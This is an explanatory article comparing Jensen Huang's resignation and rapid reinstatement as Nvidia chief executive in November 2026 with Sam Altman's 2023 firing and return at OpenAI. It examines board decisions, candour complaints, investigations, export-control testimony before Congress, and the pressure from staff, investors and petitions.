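# Jensen Huang's 2026 return to Nvidia compared with Sam Altman's 2023 return to OpenAI

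## Two chief executives who left and came back

In November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, and agreed within five days to take him back. Almost exactly three years later, Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive of Nvidia, the chipmaker he had co-founded in 1993. Nvidia's board told investors that it did not intend to reinstate him, but it did so eleven days after he left.

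Commentators compared the two cases the same day. In each, the board took a firm public position, gave it up within a week, and ended up with the same chief executive as before. But Altman and Huang left in different ways, and the two boards were in very different condition afterward.

### The companies and their boards

Nvidia designs the processors that most AI companies use to train and run their models. Its early products handled video game graphics, which require many small calculations at once, and the same kind of arithmetic turned out to suit AI. According to Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang returns as Nvidia CEO* (2026), Nvidia also funds much of the AI industry that buys its chips. It gives guarantees as well, which are promises to pay if somebody else does not. *Jensen Huang is Back. Do We Owe the Search Firm an Apology?* (Singh, 2026) recounts a television interview from the middle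 of the crisis in which the host put those guarantees at roughly $530 billion. Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, answered that the figure was about $118 billion, for land, power and buildings. Either figure was large enough that a change at the top of Nvidia was bound to worry people beyond its customers.

OpenAI is a customer of Nvidia. It trains large language models, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce new text, and sells access to them through ChatGPT and directly to other businesses. Altman co-founded it in 2015. In 2023 OpenAI had private investors but was not publicly traded, and the board of a nonprofit controlled it. Nvidia is an ordinary publicly traded company.

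A board of directors has legal authority over a company. Both boards work under the law of Delaware, where many American companies register. *Nvidia's Board Had No Choice. That Is the Scandal* (Kahl, 2026) quotes section 141(a) of the state's corporation law, which puts a corporation's business under the direction of its board. The directors appoint a chief executive to run the business from day to day. They monitor the results and can replace the chief executive if they are unhappy with them. The chair leads the board's meetings and usually speaks for it. Shareholders elect the directors of a listed company like Nvidia, whereas the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit chose their own colleagues and successors. A chief executive often has a seat on the board too, and Altman and Huang both lost theirs along with the top job.

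When a chief executive leaves suddenly, the board names an interim chief executive, often a senior manager already in the company, to run it while the directors look for a permanent successor. A board with a succession plan has already worked out who that successor might be. Reinstatement means that the board gives a departed chief executive the same post back. Both boards used the word "candour" when they explained themselves. Here it means telling the board fully and truthfully what it needs to know to oversee the company.

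### OpenAI, November 2023

On Thursday 16 November, Altman shared a stage with rivals from Google and Meta at a business summit in San Francisco. Martineau and Black, in *From King to Exile to King Again*, their account of the week for the news site The Information, place the event on the eve of his firing. They also note that the moderator was Laurene Powell Jobs, whose late husband, Steve Jobs, had lost a boardroom fight at Apple and returned to lead it after more than eleven years away.

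- Friday 17 November. Around midday the board told Altman on a video call that it was firing him. OpenAI announced the decision that afternoon, on the ground that Altman had not been consistently candid with the directors, and named Mira Murati, its chief technology officer, as interim chief executive. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, lost his position as chair of the board and quit the company within hours.
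- Sunday 19 November. Talks about a return broke down. Late that night the board replaced Murati with a second interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, a co-founder and former head of the video-streaming site Twitch.
- Monday 20 November. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman, and most of OpenAI's staff threatened to follow them.
- Tuesday 21 November. Late in the evening, when it was already Wednesday on the east coast, OpenAI announced an agreement in principle: Altman would return as chief executive, under a new board.
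- Wednesday 29 November. OpenAI confirmed that Altman was back in the post and the new board in place. Murati went back to being chief technology officer.

The agreement that brought Altman back as chief executive also changed the board. On the morning of 17 November the board had six members, including Altman and Brockman. The other four decided to fire Altman: Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, the head of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. Only D'Angelo stayed on. He was joined by Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, who became chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Altman did not regain his board seat until March 2024.

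### Nvidia, November 2026

Nvidia's sequence had fewer steps and only one interim chief executive.

- Thursday 12 November. Huang resigned, amid reports about his private conduct and a suspected foreign intelligence effort aimed at him. Kress took over as interim chief executive and kept her job as finance chief.
- Tuesday 17 November. Huang offered to come back. That evening Harvey Jones, the chair of the board, opened the call on which Nvidia presents its quarterly results to investors, and told them that the board "does not intend to reinstate Jensen as CEO".
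- Sunday 22 November. The board voted unanimously to reinstate Huang.
- Monday 23 November. A little before nine in the morning, New York time, Nvidia announced the vote. Huang became president, chief executive and a director again with immediate effect, and Kress went back to finance alone.

Jones's sentence was about as firm as a board's public statements get, and it rejected an offer that Huang had made the same day. Kress repeated the board's position on television a few hours later. According to Singh, the host asked whether Huang might take some other role, such as chief technologist or a sort of ambassador, and Kress replied that the board had determined not to reinstate him. Singh notes that she was careful to attribute the decision to the board alone. The company had also hired a search firm, which could consider both internal and external candidates.

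Jones may have been new to speaking for Nvidia. Robert Armstrong complains in *Why Nvidia had no choice but to take back Jensen Huang* (The Straits Times, 2026) that Huang had led the company with no board chair and no succession plan, which suggests that Jones became chair only when Huang left. If so, Nvidia's first chair in this period gave investors an assurance that held for less than a week.

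The date of the vote is the least certain in the list. Kahl puts it on the Sunday. Nvidia's announcement on Monday gave the result and described the discussions that led to it, but did not give the date of the vote. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Jensen Huang Reinstated As Nvidia CEO at Behest of President Trump*, President Trump publicly called for Huang's return on Sunday evening and telephoned the board shortly afterwards, and Huang was back in the job the next morning. Kahl's date fits that order if the directors met late on Sunday night, but a vote early on Monday would fit too. The gap between the vote and the announcement explains why some press reports say the board changed its mind after five days and others say six. Kahl counts from Jones's statement to the vote, while Singh and Stanciuc (2026), in *‘I can’t wait to get back to work’*, count to the announcement.

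### How long they were gone, and how they went

From 12 November to 23 November is eleven days, as Singh counts it and as Parekh (2026) does in *‘Deus Ex Machina’ in AI. Nvidia, Jensen, Trump & Vibe Hacks*. Tian (2026), in *Nvidia’s board ousted Jensen Huang for a “lack of candor”*, counts twelve, which is correct only if one includes both the day Huang left and the day he returned.

Altman's absence is harder to measure than most retellings suggest. Martineau and Black write of 120 hours of chaos, or five days, but Altman and OpenAI agreed in principle on his return about four and a half days after the firing. OpenAI did not confirm the new arrangement until 29 November. On that stricter count Altman was out for twelve days, one more than Huang. Nobody seriously doubted who would be running OpenAI after the agreement that Tuesday night, so "within days" is a fair description, but the contrast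 with Nvidia's eleven days is somewhat weaker than it appears.

A more important difference is that OpenAI's board fired Altman, whereas Huang resigned. Much of the writing about Nvidia blurs this. *Silicon Valley got just what it wanted on Jensen*, by the political scientist Farrell (2026), says Huang "was fired", and Tian uses the word "ousted". News reports from the day he returned, including Stanciuc's and *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (Orton, 2026), say he resigned, as Jones also told investors. The two versions may not differ much in substance, since executives often resign because the directors have let them know what will happen if they don't, and according to Tian's title the board had its own reason to want Huang gone.

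Still, the two departures began differently, so the boards later had different decisions to reverse. OpenAI's directors removed Altman without warning and then reversed that removal. Huang initiated his own departure, which Nvidia's directors accepted, unanimously by Jones's account, and they later reversed their refusal of 17 November. Commentators who say that both boards sacked a chief executive and then lost their nerve are right about OpenAI but only roughly half right about Nvidia, whose board reversed a decision but had not sacked Huang.

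At OpenAI, most of the directors who had fired Altman gave up their seats as part of the deal, and a largely new board oversaw his return. Tian stresses that at Nvidia the same directors who had parted with Huang brought him back. Jones remained chair, and Huang rejoined the board at once, whereas Altman had waited more than three months. *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang* (Nolan, 2026) draws an awkward contrast between the unanimous vote and the chair's statement of a few days before. OpenAI's new directors had not been on the board for the firing, but the Nvidia directors who voted to reinstate Huang had all been there for the refusal.

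### Who drew the comparison, and in what words

The plainest comparison appeared on the technology news site Futurism. On the day of the announcement, Tangermann (2026), in *Nvidia Decides That Profits Are More Important Than Not Sleeping With Subordinates*, called the reversal "strongly reminiscent" of Altman's ouster and "almost immediate rehiring". The similarity is in the sequence of events, in which a chief executive leaves and soon returns, and Tangermann draws no lesson from OpenAI. The piece suggests that Nvidia's board either lied on 17 November or was hiding serious internal disagreements, but also that the damage to the share price may have forced the directors to take Huang back. If so, they may well have meant what they said on 17 November.

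Michael Parekh, who writes a daily newsletter on AI, drew the closest parallel between the two returns but predicted that the second would end differently. "The Blip" is a nickname for the events of November 2023 that OpenAI's own staff took up. In *‘Forgive and Forget’ in AI. Trump, Jensen, Board & Muse. ARD #214*, Parekh (2026) calls Altman's firing and rehiring "the first Blip" and Huang's eleven days the "Mega-Blip", or sometimes Blip 4.0. According to Parekh, everyone at the centre of the Nvidia affair hoped the public would forget it as it had forgotten the first one. He thought this "a big ask", because members of Congress from both parties had already attacked Huang's reinstatement and he was due to appear before them.

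In *Nvidia's shocking U-turn is bad news for Anthropic*, the Bloomberg columnist Olson (2026) compares the two boards and argues that Nvidia's directors lost credibility "just as quickly" as OpenAI's had. A week earlier, Olson had welcomed Huang's departure as a first sign of proper accountability for the industry's leaders, so the column is partly a retraction. Mowshowitz, who covered the 2023 events at length as "the Battle of the Board", compares the people who campaigned for each man. Mowshowitz argues that Huang's supporters were following the example of Altman's by celebrating the return as a vindication and attacking those who had stood in the way.

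The Irish Times published *Myth of the founder endures as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia* on 24 November 2026 and *Tech sector is trapped by its own cult of personality* two days later. It tagged both articles with Huang's and Altman's names, and added Steve Jobs, Bill Gates, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg to the second. Among those names, Altman's return looks less like a close parallel to Huang's than another example of the tech sector's old habit of elevating its leaders.

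Altman was more careful than any of them. While Huang was still out of the job, Altman told the news site Semafor that he did not know enough to say whether Huang should return, though he thought that people still trusted Nvidia's guarantees (Constantin, 2026, *'Heroes have flaws'*).

### Four claims in one comparison

Writers therefore use the comparison between OpenAI and Nvidia to make at least four separate claims, and evidence for one may not support another.

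1. The boards lost credibility in the same way. This is close to Olson's claim, though Olson's own words concern speed, and two boards can lose credibility equally fast for quite different reasons. Tian's article supplies a harsher judgement on one of the two: Jeffrey Sonnenfeld of Yale, who has studied boards for five decades, has never seen a weaker one than Nvidia's. Credibility here means that people outside the boardroom believe the directors will stand by what they announce. OpenAI's directors announced a firing that they could not make stick, and most of them lost their seats. Nvidia's announced a refusal, abandoned it, and kept theirs. Whether that counts as "the same way" depends on what the directors knew when they took each decision and how well they explained it, as much as on how soon they gave in.

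2. The chief executives had made themselves impossible to remove. Taken literally this is false, since both men were out of their jobs for a time. What its supporters mean is that no board could have kept them out, and there are two versions of the idea. Mowshowitz writes of leaders who threaten to "blow up their companies" if anyone dismisses them. That is a matter of leverage, the power to make a board's decision costly, whether by quitting, selling shares or taking business elsewhere. Armstrong has in mind something less dramatic, an organisation chart on which every arrow led to Huang. That is key-person dependence: the share of a company's value or working ability that would go if one person went. It can build up without anybody threatening anything. Parekh reports that Huang, back at work, told his staff that Nvidia needed no succession plan, and pointed to a structure in which some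 60 people report to him directly. The words "made themselves" add a further charge, that the chief executives brought the situation about, and this needs its own evidence for each of them. Mowshowitz believes that Huang did it deliberately. Armstrong treats it as bad management, which would have produced the same result.

3. A cult of founders protects them. A cult of personality, in the sense that matters here, is admiration for a leader strong enough to shield that leader from the rules applied to others. The Irish Times put the idea into both of its headlines. Kitson (2026), in *Why Big Tech fought to save Jensen Huang*, traces it to a belief long held in Silicon Valley that certain founders are inseparable from the companies they built. It is easy to run this together with the claim about removal, but they can come apart. A company might depend heavily on a founder whom nobody much likes,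 and investors might want that founder back for reasons of plain arithmetic. Nvidia's shares fell 23 per cent in a week after Huang left and rose 31 per cent on his return, and those figures alone cannot tell a worshipper from an accountant. To support the claim about a cult, one would have to show people excusing in Huang or Altman what they would have punished in a hired manager of equal value to the company.

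4. Other AI companies should take a lesson. Olson addresses this one to Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models and a competitor of OpenAI, which had sold shares to the public for the first time only the week before. It differs in kind from the other claims, being advice, and it can fail even if all of them are true, because the company receiving the advice may resemble neither OpenAI nor Nvidia in the respect that counts. In Olson's column the advice hardly rests on OpenAI at all. The lesson there is that friendship with the president pays, and no president had a hand in Altman's return.

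## Why each left, and what was looked into

Much of the writing about Altman and Huang does not distinguish between the quite different reasons a board can have for parting with a chief executive. At least four come up in the two cases.

- Lack of candour. The executive has told the directors something false, or has kept quiet about something that mattered to them. To prove it, someone has to establish what the executive knew and what the directors heard, so the evidence is mostly emails, minutes and the directors' own memories. The company may otherwise be doing very well.
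- Misconduct. The executive has harmed someone, for instance by bullying staff or taking money. Victims, witnesses and accounts supply the evidence. A board may know all about the misconduct, in which case candour is not the problem.
- Breach of a company code. Here the question is whether an act falls under a written rule. A relationship between two consenting adults is legal, but many companies forbid it, or insist on hearing about it, when one of the two decides the other's pay. If the executive admits the act, there is little left to investigate apart from how serious it was.
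- Security risk. This is a judgement about what might happen. A person whom a foreign intelligence service is trying to get close to may be a risk without having done anything wrong. Intelligence agencies hold most of the evidence, and directors rarely get to see it.

A single event can raise several of these concerns at once. A chief executive who hides a relationship with a customer's employee may have broken the company's code of conduct, created an opportunity for a foreign intelligence service and kept the board uninformed. Clearing the executive on one of these concerns does not resolve the others.

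### OpenAI's complaint about Altman

The only reason OpenAI's board gave when it announced Altman's firing on 17 November 2023 was that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". The directors wrote that this had hindered them in doing their job and that they no longer had confidence in him. They gave no example, so employees and investors had almost nothing with which to judge the accusation that week. On 18 November, Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, told staff that the firing was due to a breakdown in communication, not to malfeasance or to the company's finances, safety or security practices.

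Toner gave more details in May 2024, six months after Altman's removal, on the podcast *The TED AI Show*. She said the directors had learned of ChatGPT's November 2022 release from Twitter. She also said Altman had presented himself as a director with no financial interest in OpenAI without telling them that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, and had several times given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. By her account, after she co-wrote a research paper that compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic, he told other directors untrue things to get her off the board.

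Keach Hagey's book *The Optimist* (2025) gives more detail on the last two complaints. Altman told the board that a joint OpenAI-Microsoft safety panel had approved three new GPT-4 features. Toner asked for the paperwork and found that the panel had approved only one. Altman later told Sutskever that McCauley wanted Toner to leave the board, though McCauley had not said this.

These complaints vary in seriousness. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, the directors who joined when Altman returned, responded to the one about ChatGPT in The Economist. They wrote that OpenAI had released it as a research project, built on a model that had already been available for more than eight months. OpenAI said that Altman's ownership of the fund was temporary and that he did not profit from it, and it moved the fund out of his name in 2024. Both complaints are about things Altman didn't tell the board, and reasonable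 people can disagree over whether a board needed to hear about a research demo. The complaint about the fund is more serious, because directors do need to know about a colleague's interests. The alleged false statements are the most serious, because directors could check each one against a document or with a colleague, and according to Hagey they did.

Sutskever's evidence is more detailed but less direct. Lawyers questioned him under oath in October 2025 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman, which went to trial in 2026. He testified that the independent directors had asked him for material, that he had sent them a 52-page memo in a disappearing email, and that he thought they should fire Altman. He opened the memo by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. He did not show it to Altman because he expected Altman to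 find a way to make the problem disappear.

Parts of the same testimony help Altman. Most of the screenshots in the memo came from Mira Murati, and for some claims Sutskever had relied on her account of what other people had told her, without asking them himself. A memo based partly on secondhand accounts is a good reason to open an inquiry, but a weaker reason to dismiss someone without one. Sutskever said he had since learned how important firsthand knowledge is. He also called the board's process rushed and blamed the directors' inexperience.

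The memo also included a charge that went beyond candour, that Altman set executives against one another. That would be bad management, perhaps misconduct, even if the board knew of it. Toner and McCauley went further in The Economist in May 2024, writing that senior leaders had told them of a "toxic culture of lying" and of behaviour that could be described as psychological abuse. The board had not publicly mentioned any such charge in 2023.

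Altman has conceded much less. In March 2024 he said he had believed that a former director, Toner, was harming OpenAI, and that he should have handled the matter "with more grace and care". He apologised for how he treated her but did not admit to misleading anyone.

### The WilmerHale review

When OpenAI confirmed Altman's return on 29 November 2023, the new board promised an independent review of what had happened. Taylor and Summers oversaw the review and hired the law firm WilmerHale on 8 December. OpenAI published the outcome on 8 March 2024.

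WilmerHale's lawyers read more than 30,000 documents and held what OpenAI called "dozens" of interviews, with former directors, executives, advisers to the old board and other witnesses. The firm found that the old board had fired Altman because of a breakdown in the relationship and a loss of trust, not out of concern about product safety or security, the pace of development, the company's finances or its statements to investors and customers. It also found that the directors had acted on a shortened timetable, without a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond, and had not expected to destabilise the company. It concluded that the board had acted within its "broad discretion" in firing him, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

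Few kinds of conduct oblige a board to fire a chief executive. The old board had never claimed that it had to fire Altman, only that it had lost confidence in him, and the lawyers accepted that it was entitled to act on that. OpenAI's published summary of the findings does not settle the question the firing had raised, whether Altman had misled the directors. A loss of trust is equally consistent with Altman having lied and with the directors having misjudged an honest chief executive. The summary contains no witness accounts or documents, and it does not address the safety approvals, the fund and the attempt to remove Toner individually. Toner and McCauley complained afterwards that OpenAI had told its staff, the press and the public very little about what the investigators found.

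Taylor and Summers took the review as a vindication and pointed to its finding that safety concerns had not motivated the firing. Their reading is partly fair, because many people in 2023 had guessed that the directors fired Altman over some alarming piece of research, and WilmerHale's finding is strong evidence against that. But it does not undermine Toner's complaints, which were mostly about honesty.

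### Nvidia's reasons, which changed

Nvidia's board gave its reasons in stages. According to Kahn (2026) in *The downfall of Jensen Huang, AI's $5.7 trillion man*, events began with reports that American intelligence agencies believed Huang had had a relationship with someone working for Chinese intelligence. The person was a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that had bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. Huang disputes the suspicion that the person was a Chinese asset, according to PBS News in *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (December 2026), and Beijing has also denied the allegation.

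In an email to staff on 8 November, which Nvidia released as *A Message to Our Company*, Huang admitted that he had been unfaithful to his wife, apologised, and promised to cooperate with an investigation into the security concerns. The same day, Nvidia announced that a committee of independent directors, who are not part of the company's management, would oversee an investigation into reports that Huang had been "the target of a foreign intelligence effort". The directors added that they had no reason to believe anyone had compromised national security or Nvidia's secrets, and that they had confidence in Huang, so they were already leaning towards a conclusion when they opened the investigation. Two days later, Nvidia named Joon H. Kim, a former acting US attorney in New York, and his law firm, Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz, as the investigators.

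The board backed Huang for four days. The New York Times then reported allegations of a second relationship, with an Nvidia executive who reported directly to him, and he resigned the next morning. Nvidia gave no reason for his departure, thanked him for his "immeasurable contributions" and appointed Harvey Jones as its first chair.

On 17 November, Jones gave investors a reason for Huang's departure, saying that private conduct had come to light that was "inconsistent with the company's code of conduct" (quoted by Kahl) and with its standards and culture. This could refer to either relationship, but the order of events suggests the reported one with a subordinate. The directors still professed confidence in Huang on the day he told the whole company he had been unfaithful, and they accepted his resignation the morning after the second report. *Nvidia board joins Jensen Huang under scrutiny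 after reinstating embattled CEO* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) connects the resignation with the first relationship instead, so the cause is not settled.

The grounds for Huang's return were different again. On 23 November Nvidia announced that its directors had met Huang several times and were now "satisfied with respect to Mr. Huang's candor and ability to lead". After hearing from senior levels of the US government, they were also confident that he posed no national security risk, but they did not mention the code of conduct.

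Kahl makes much of this gap, arguing that Huang left because of his conduct and returned because of his candour and a security clearance of sorts, while nobody explained what had become of the conduct issue. The criticism is mostly right. Tian's headline, though, gives a "lack of candor" as the board's reason for parting with Huang. If the directors privately held that against him, their later statement answered a real complaint that they had not spelled out. The breach of the code would still be unresolved. A board may decide that a breach deserves a reprimand, a pay cut or nothing at all, but Nvidia's directors announced no such decision. For this reason, the governance experts in CBS News' *Huang's return as Nvidia CEO raises questions about its board, experts said* doubted that the board was committed to enforcing the company's own rules.

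### Export controls, and what Huang told Congress

Huang's relationship with the Megaspeed executive would have been awkward at any company, but it was worse at Nvidia because the United States restricts sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. American officials had been investigating whether Megaspeed was passing Nvidia's chips on to Chinese users, which made it worse still. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

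Huang testified about this under oath before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) gives the dates from his account. He became aware of the government's investigation in 2024. Nvidia later learned that Megaspeed did not want it to look into some of the chips in its data centres, and in June 2025 put the company on a "no-sell" list. Huang also told the senators he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, which he and Nvidia had long denied.

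His defence was that this happened further down the supply chain. Nvidia sells chips to computer makers, who build them into systems for data centres and cloud providers, and the eventual users are not Nvidia's customers. He said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a buyer it thought would divert them. He described new software called Fleet Intelligence, meant to help locate chips after sale, but conceded that not every customer or country would accept it. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that a Justice Department official told Newsweek that day that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. That helps Huang, but it is weaker than a finding that he did nothing wrong, and inquiries are still running.

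The testimony most relevant to the comparison with Altman was a brief exchange in which Pete Ricketts, a Republican senator, asked Huang whether he had misled Nvidia's board. Huang replied, "I did not volunteer my affairs to the board of directors," and added that the directors had not questioned him directly about the relationships until recently. Ricketts said he did not believe a word of it and called for subpoenas to make the directors testify.

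If Huang's answer is true, he did not lie to the board. But candour also means telling a board what it needs to know without being asked, and Nvidia's directors would surely have wanted to know that their chief executive was close to an executive of a customer under federal investigation. His silence would be far worse if the relationship overlapped with the investigation or the no-sell listing than if it ended before anyone at Nvidia had reason to worry about Megaspeed.

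Huang's answer also makes his case more like Altman's than the boards' public reasons suggest. Toner complained that Altman had not volunteered information about ChatGPT and the startup fund. Huang has admitted under oath to a similar omission, about a matter with more obvious consequences. By 3 December 2026 Nvidia's directors had already declared themselves satisfied, but on candour alone they arguably had a stronger documented case than OpenAI's directors had made public in November 2023.

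The House of Representatives held two closed sessions before the Senate hearing. Huang answered questions for more than eleven hours on 1 December, and Nvidia's general counsel, its most senior lawyer, for nine hours on 2 December. Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said that the lawyer's evidence "absolutely" contradicted Huang's and that Huang had often replied that he did not know or could not recall. *Nvidia lawyer 'absolutely' contradicted Jensen Huang* (Paoletto, 2026) gives no example from Mast, so an outsider cannot tell whether the contradiction concerned anything important. Mast also said he believed that the general counsel had not known about the relationship with the Megaspeed executive. If so, the person responsible for Nvidia's legal compliance was unaware of a fact about the company's dealings with a suspect customer. Gregory Meeks,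 a Democrat on the committee, said the lawyer had testified that this executive once asked Huang for a government-relations job at Nvidia.

Senators from both parties were as sceptical as Mast. Catherine Cortez Masto, a Democrat, told Huang she could not tell whether she was looking at "willful blindness or just plain incompetence". Nvidia replied that Huang had made clear that the company complies with export law and has new safeguards. Much of the senators' anger was about what Huang had told the public about smuggling, which is separate from what he told his board. The directors may have known all about Megaspeed's place on the no-sell list but nothing about the relationship, or they may have known about neither, and subpoenas would be one way to find out.

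### What each board knew before the return

| | OpenAI | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Before the departure | Directors gathered documents and complaints in private and did not ask Altman to answer them | The board opened an inquiry on 8 November and named its lawyers on 10 November; Huang resigned on 12 November |
| Between departure and return | Emmett Shear, the second interim chief executive, promised an outside investigation, which had not begun | Directors met Huang several times and heard from the government; the lawyers had not finished |
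| After the return | WilmerHale review, December 2023 to March 2024 | The committee's inquiry goes on; House sessions on 1 and 2 December, Senate hearing on 3 December |
| Who oversees the later inquiry | Two directors who joined after the firing | Independent directors, all of whom had voted for the return |
| Board seat | Altman regained it when the review ended | Huang regained it at once |

Both boards brought the chief executive back before an outside investigator had reported. Nvidia's lawyers had been at work for twelve days when the directors voted, while OpenAI had not yet hired any. That makes Nvidia's timing look slightly better, but an unfinished inquiry is not much use to directors who have to vote. OpenAI's new directors could at least say that they were starting fresh, whereas Nvidia's directors reinstated a man already under investigation without waiting for the results.

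The people in charge of the inquiries also differed. Taylor and Summers had taken no part in firing Altman, but they were hardly neutral, since they owed their seats to the agreement that restored him. Nvidia's committee members are independent of management, but they all joined the unanimous vote for Huang's return and so publicly endorsed him as the right person to lead the company. If Kim brings them evidence that he isn't, they will have to announce, for the second time in a few weeks or months, that they were wrong.

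### Returning first and inquiring later

There is a respectable case for reinstating someone before an inquiry is finished. A proper inquiry takes months, and the company may lose staff and customers while it waits. The accused person may be innocent, and should not have to spend three months out of a job to prove it. If the board removed them without a hearing, reinstating them while one takes place corrects that mistake.

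This argument fits OpenAI fairly well. The old board had acted without a full inquiry, as WilmerHale later confirmed, and trust had broken down between Altman and a handful of directors, most of whom were leaving. OpenAI also didn't return Altman to the board until the lawyers had finished. The argument is weaker against Toner's charge, which was about how Altman treated the people who oversaw him. If she was right, the new directors had inherited the problem, and Altman, already back as chief executive, was one of the people giving them information.

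Nvidia is harder to defend than OpenAI, though how much harder depends on the reason given for Huang's departure. The code of conduct issue needed the least investigation because Huang had admitted to infidelity and the directors could question him and the subordinate about the rest. They could properly have chosen and announced a lesser penalty within days.

Nvidia's directors were satisfied with Huang's candour after a series of conversations with him. They may have been right, but they were taking his word. Testing his candour required comparing his statements with an independent record, which Kim's team was still collecting when the board voted. Huang also again controls the pay and careers of some of the people the investigators may need to interview, including the sixty or so executives who report to him.

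Waiting matters most on the question of security, because any harm would happen while Huang is in office. Mowshowitz, who had predicted that Huang would not return, admits expecting the security concerns to be a bigger obstacle than they were. The directors relied on the government's assurance, which was not foolish, since the government has access to intelligence that they don't have. But in doing so they adopted a conclusion on the question they had hired Kim to examine.

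Nvidia announced a new committee of independent directors to oversee export compliance and national security risks. It also began searching for a chief compliance officer, who will report to a board committee and not to Huang. These are substantive steps that may reduce the risk of a future failure, but they do not address what has already happened.

Kahl's strongest doubt is whether the inquiry can still change anything, since the directors may not realistically be able to remove Huang again after a presidential campaign for his return and a leap in the share price. Eric Talley, a Columbia law professor whom Kahl cites, said they were in effect choosing to "roll the dice" on the results. Kahl's doubt is probably justified for middling findings, such as poor judgement or more things that Huang failed to mention. A serious finding would be different, especially if prosecutors or a congressional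 committee reached it too, because keeping Huang might then harm the company more than losing him.

The directors could instead have left Kress, who was already running the company, in charge until Kim reported, with Huang on leave or in a narrower role. They have promised that the investigation "will proceed to conclusion", but they gave no date for this in their statements of 8 and 23 November and did not commit to publishing Kim's findings.

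## How staff, investors and the share price pressed the boards

Leaving Kress in charge until the lawyers reported would have done little harm if Nvidia could manage without Huang for a few months. Investors and many employees doubted that it could, and their doubts made waiting damaging. OpenAI's directors had faced the same problem more bluntly three years earlier, when nearly all the company's employees threatened to leave.

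### How dependence turns into leverage

When a company depends heavily on its chief executive, employees, shareholders and customers have leverage over the board even without a vote. If the board dismisses the chief executive, employees who hold shares expect them to lose value, so jobs elsewhere become more attractive. The first departures make the company worse for those who stay, and some of them follow. Investors anticipate this and sell, while customers delay orders until they know who is in charge. The directors then face a loss far larger than the value of the chief executive's daily work, even if the chief executive does nothing to encourage it. As in a bank run, people who would have been happy to stay have a reason to leave before others do, and reinstating the chief executive is the quickest way to stop this.

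A chief executive can also have leverage over the board even if the company doesn't depend much on them. If nine-tenths of a company's staff threaten to resign over the firing of a mediocre boss, the company is in as much trouble as if the boss were brilliant. So when a board gives way, outsiders can tell that the pressure was great, but not whether the chief executive was hard to replace.

### OpenAI's staff letter and Microsoft's offer

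On Monday 20 November 2023, OpenAI's employees sent the directors an open letter. The signers called the board incapable of overseeing the company and wrote that they might resign and join Microsoft unless all the directors stepped down and reinstated Altman and Brockman. About 500 of roughly 770 employees had signed by the morning, and 738 by the evening. Murati and Sutskever both signed. Sutskever had helped to fire Altman three days before and now said publicly that he regretted it. The signers also suggested Bret Taylor as a new director, and he later joined the board.

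Several hundred people who resign together usually can't all find good jobs in the same week, but Microsoft removed that obstacle for OpenAI's staff. In the early hours of that Monday, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group there, and according to the letter, Microsoft had assured OpenAI's staff of a place for every one of them. Its chief technology officer later said publicly that it would match their pay. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, ran OpenAI's models on its own computers and had rights to use much of its technology. The staff could therefore have continued much of their work at Microsoft, leaving OpenAI's directors with very few researchers.

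It is less certain that OpenAI's employees would have left. One told Business Insider that December that hardly anyone had wanted to work for Microsoft, and that some had signed the letter under pressure from colleagues. But the directors could find out only by risking the departures.

The employees also had money at stake. OpenAI's staff could not sell their shares on a stock exchange, so they had to wait for the company to arrange a buyer. In November 2023 the investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, roughly three times its valuation earlier that year. Long-serving staff could make millions of dollars from the sale. With Altman gone, the buyers might withdraw or offer less. Staff therefore had reason to want him back out of both loyalty and self-interest, and the number of signatures can't be used to tell how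 much each contributed. The sale went ahead after his return, at a valuation of at least $80 billion.

OpenAI had no public share price, and the nearest substitute was Microsoft's. Microsoft's investors apparently valued Altman at either company. The shares fell by a little under 2 per cent on the Friday he was fired and rose by about 2 per cent to a record on the Monday, after investors learned that he was joining Microsoft.

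Toner has since disputed that the board had run out of options. On *The TED AI Show* she said that employees had heard of only two outcomes, Altman's immediate return with a new board or the destruction of the company, and that others were possible. She added that people were afraid to oppose him. If she is right, some of the 738 signatories signed out of fear, though their signatures were just as effective. Altman was not one of OpenAI's scientists, and its research did not obviously depend on him, but the company came to depend on him that Monday because the scientists had said they would follow him out.

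### The campaigns at Nvidia

Huang's supporters also acted quickly, and a petition called "Stand With Jensen" was circulating online within hours of his resignation. *Jensen Huang’s return is what Silicon Valley wanted* (Garfinkle, 2026) lists among the signers Elon Musk, Tim Sweeney of the games company Epic, Tobias Lütke of Shopify, the fund manager Gavin Baker and Travis Kalanick, whom investors forced out as Uber's chief executive in 2017. Ali Ghodsi, who runs the data company Databricks, signed with the comment "Nvidia runs on Jensen! Bring him back!"

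Several of these people sympathized with Huang but also had business ties to Nvidia. Musk's companies buy huge numbers of Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia has invested in Databricks. *How did Jensen Huang return to Nvidia so quickly?* (Mathis, 2026) quotes David Goldman of CNN, who thought tech leaders were "desperate" to have Huang back because he was the "top dealmaker" at a company that had lent heavily to AI firms. Goldman also thought they might be better off without him, since some of his deals had put Nvidia at risk and a more cautious company would play by the rules.

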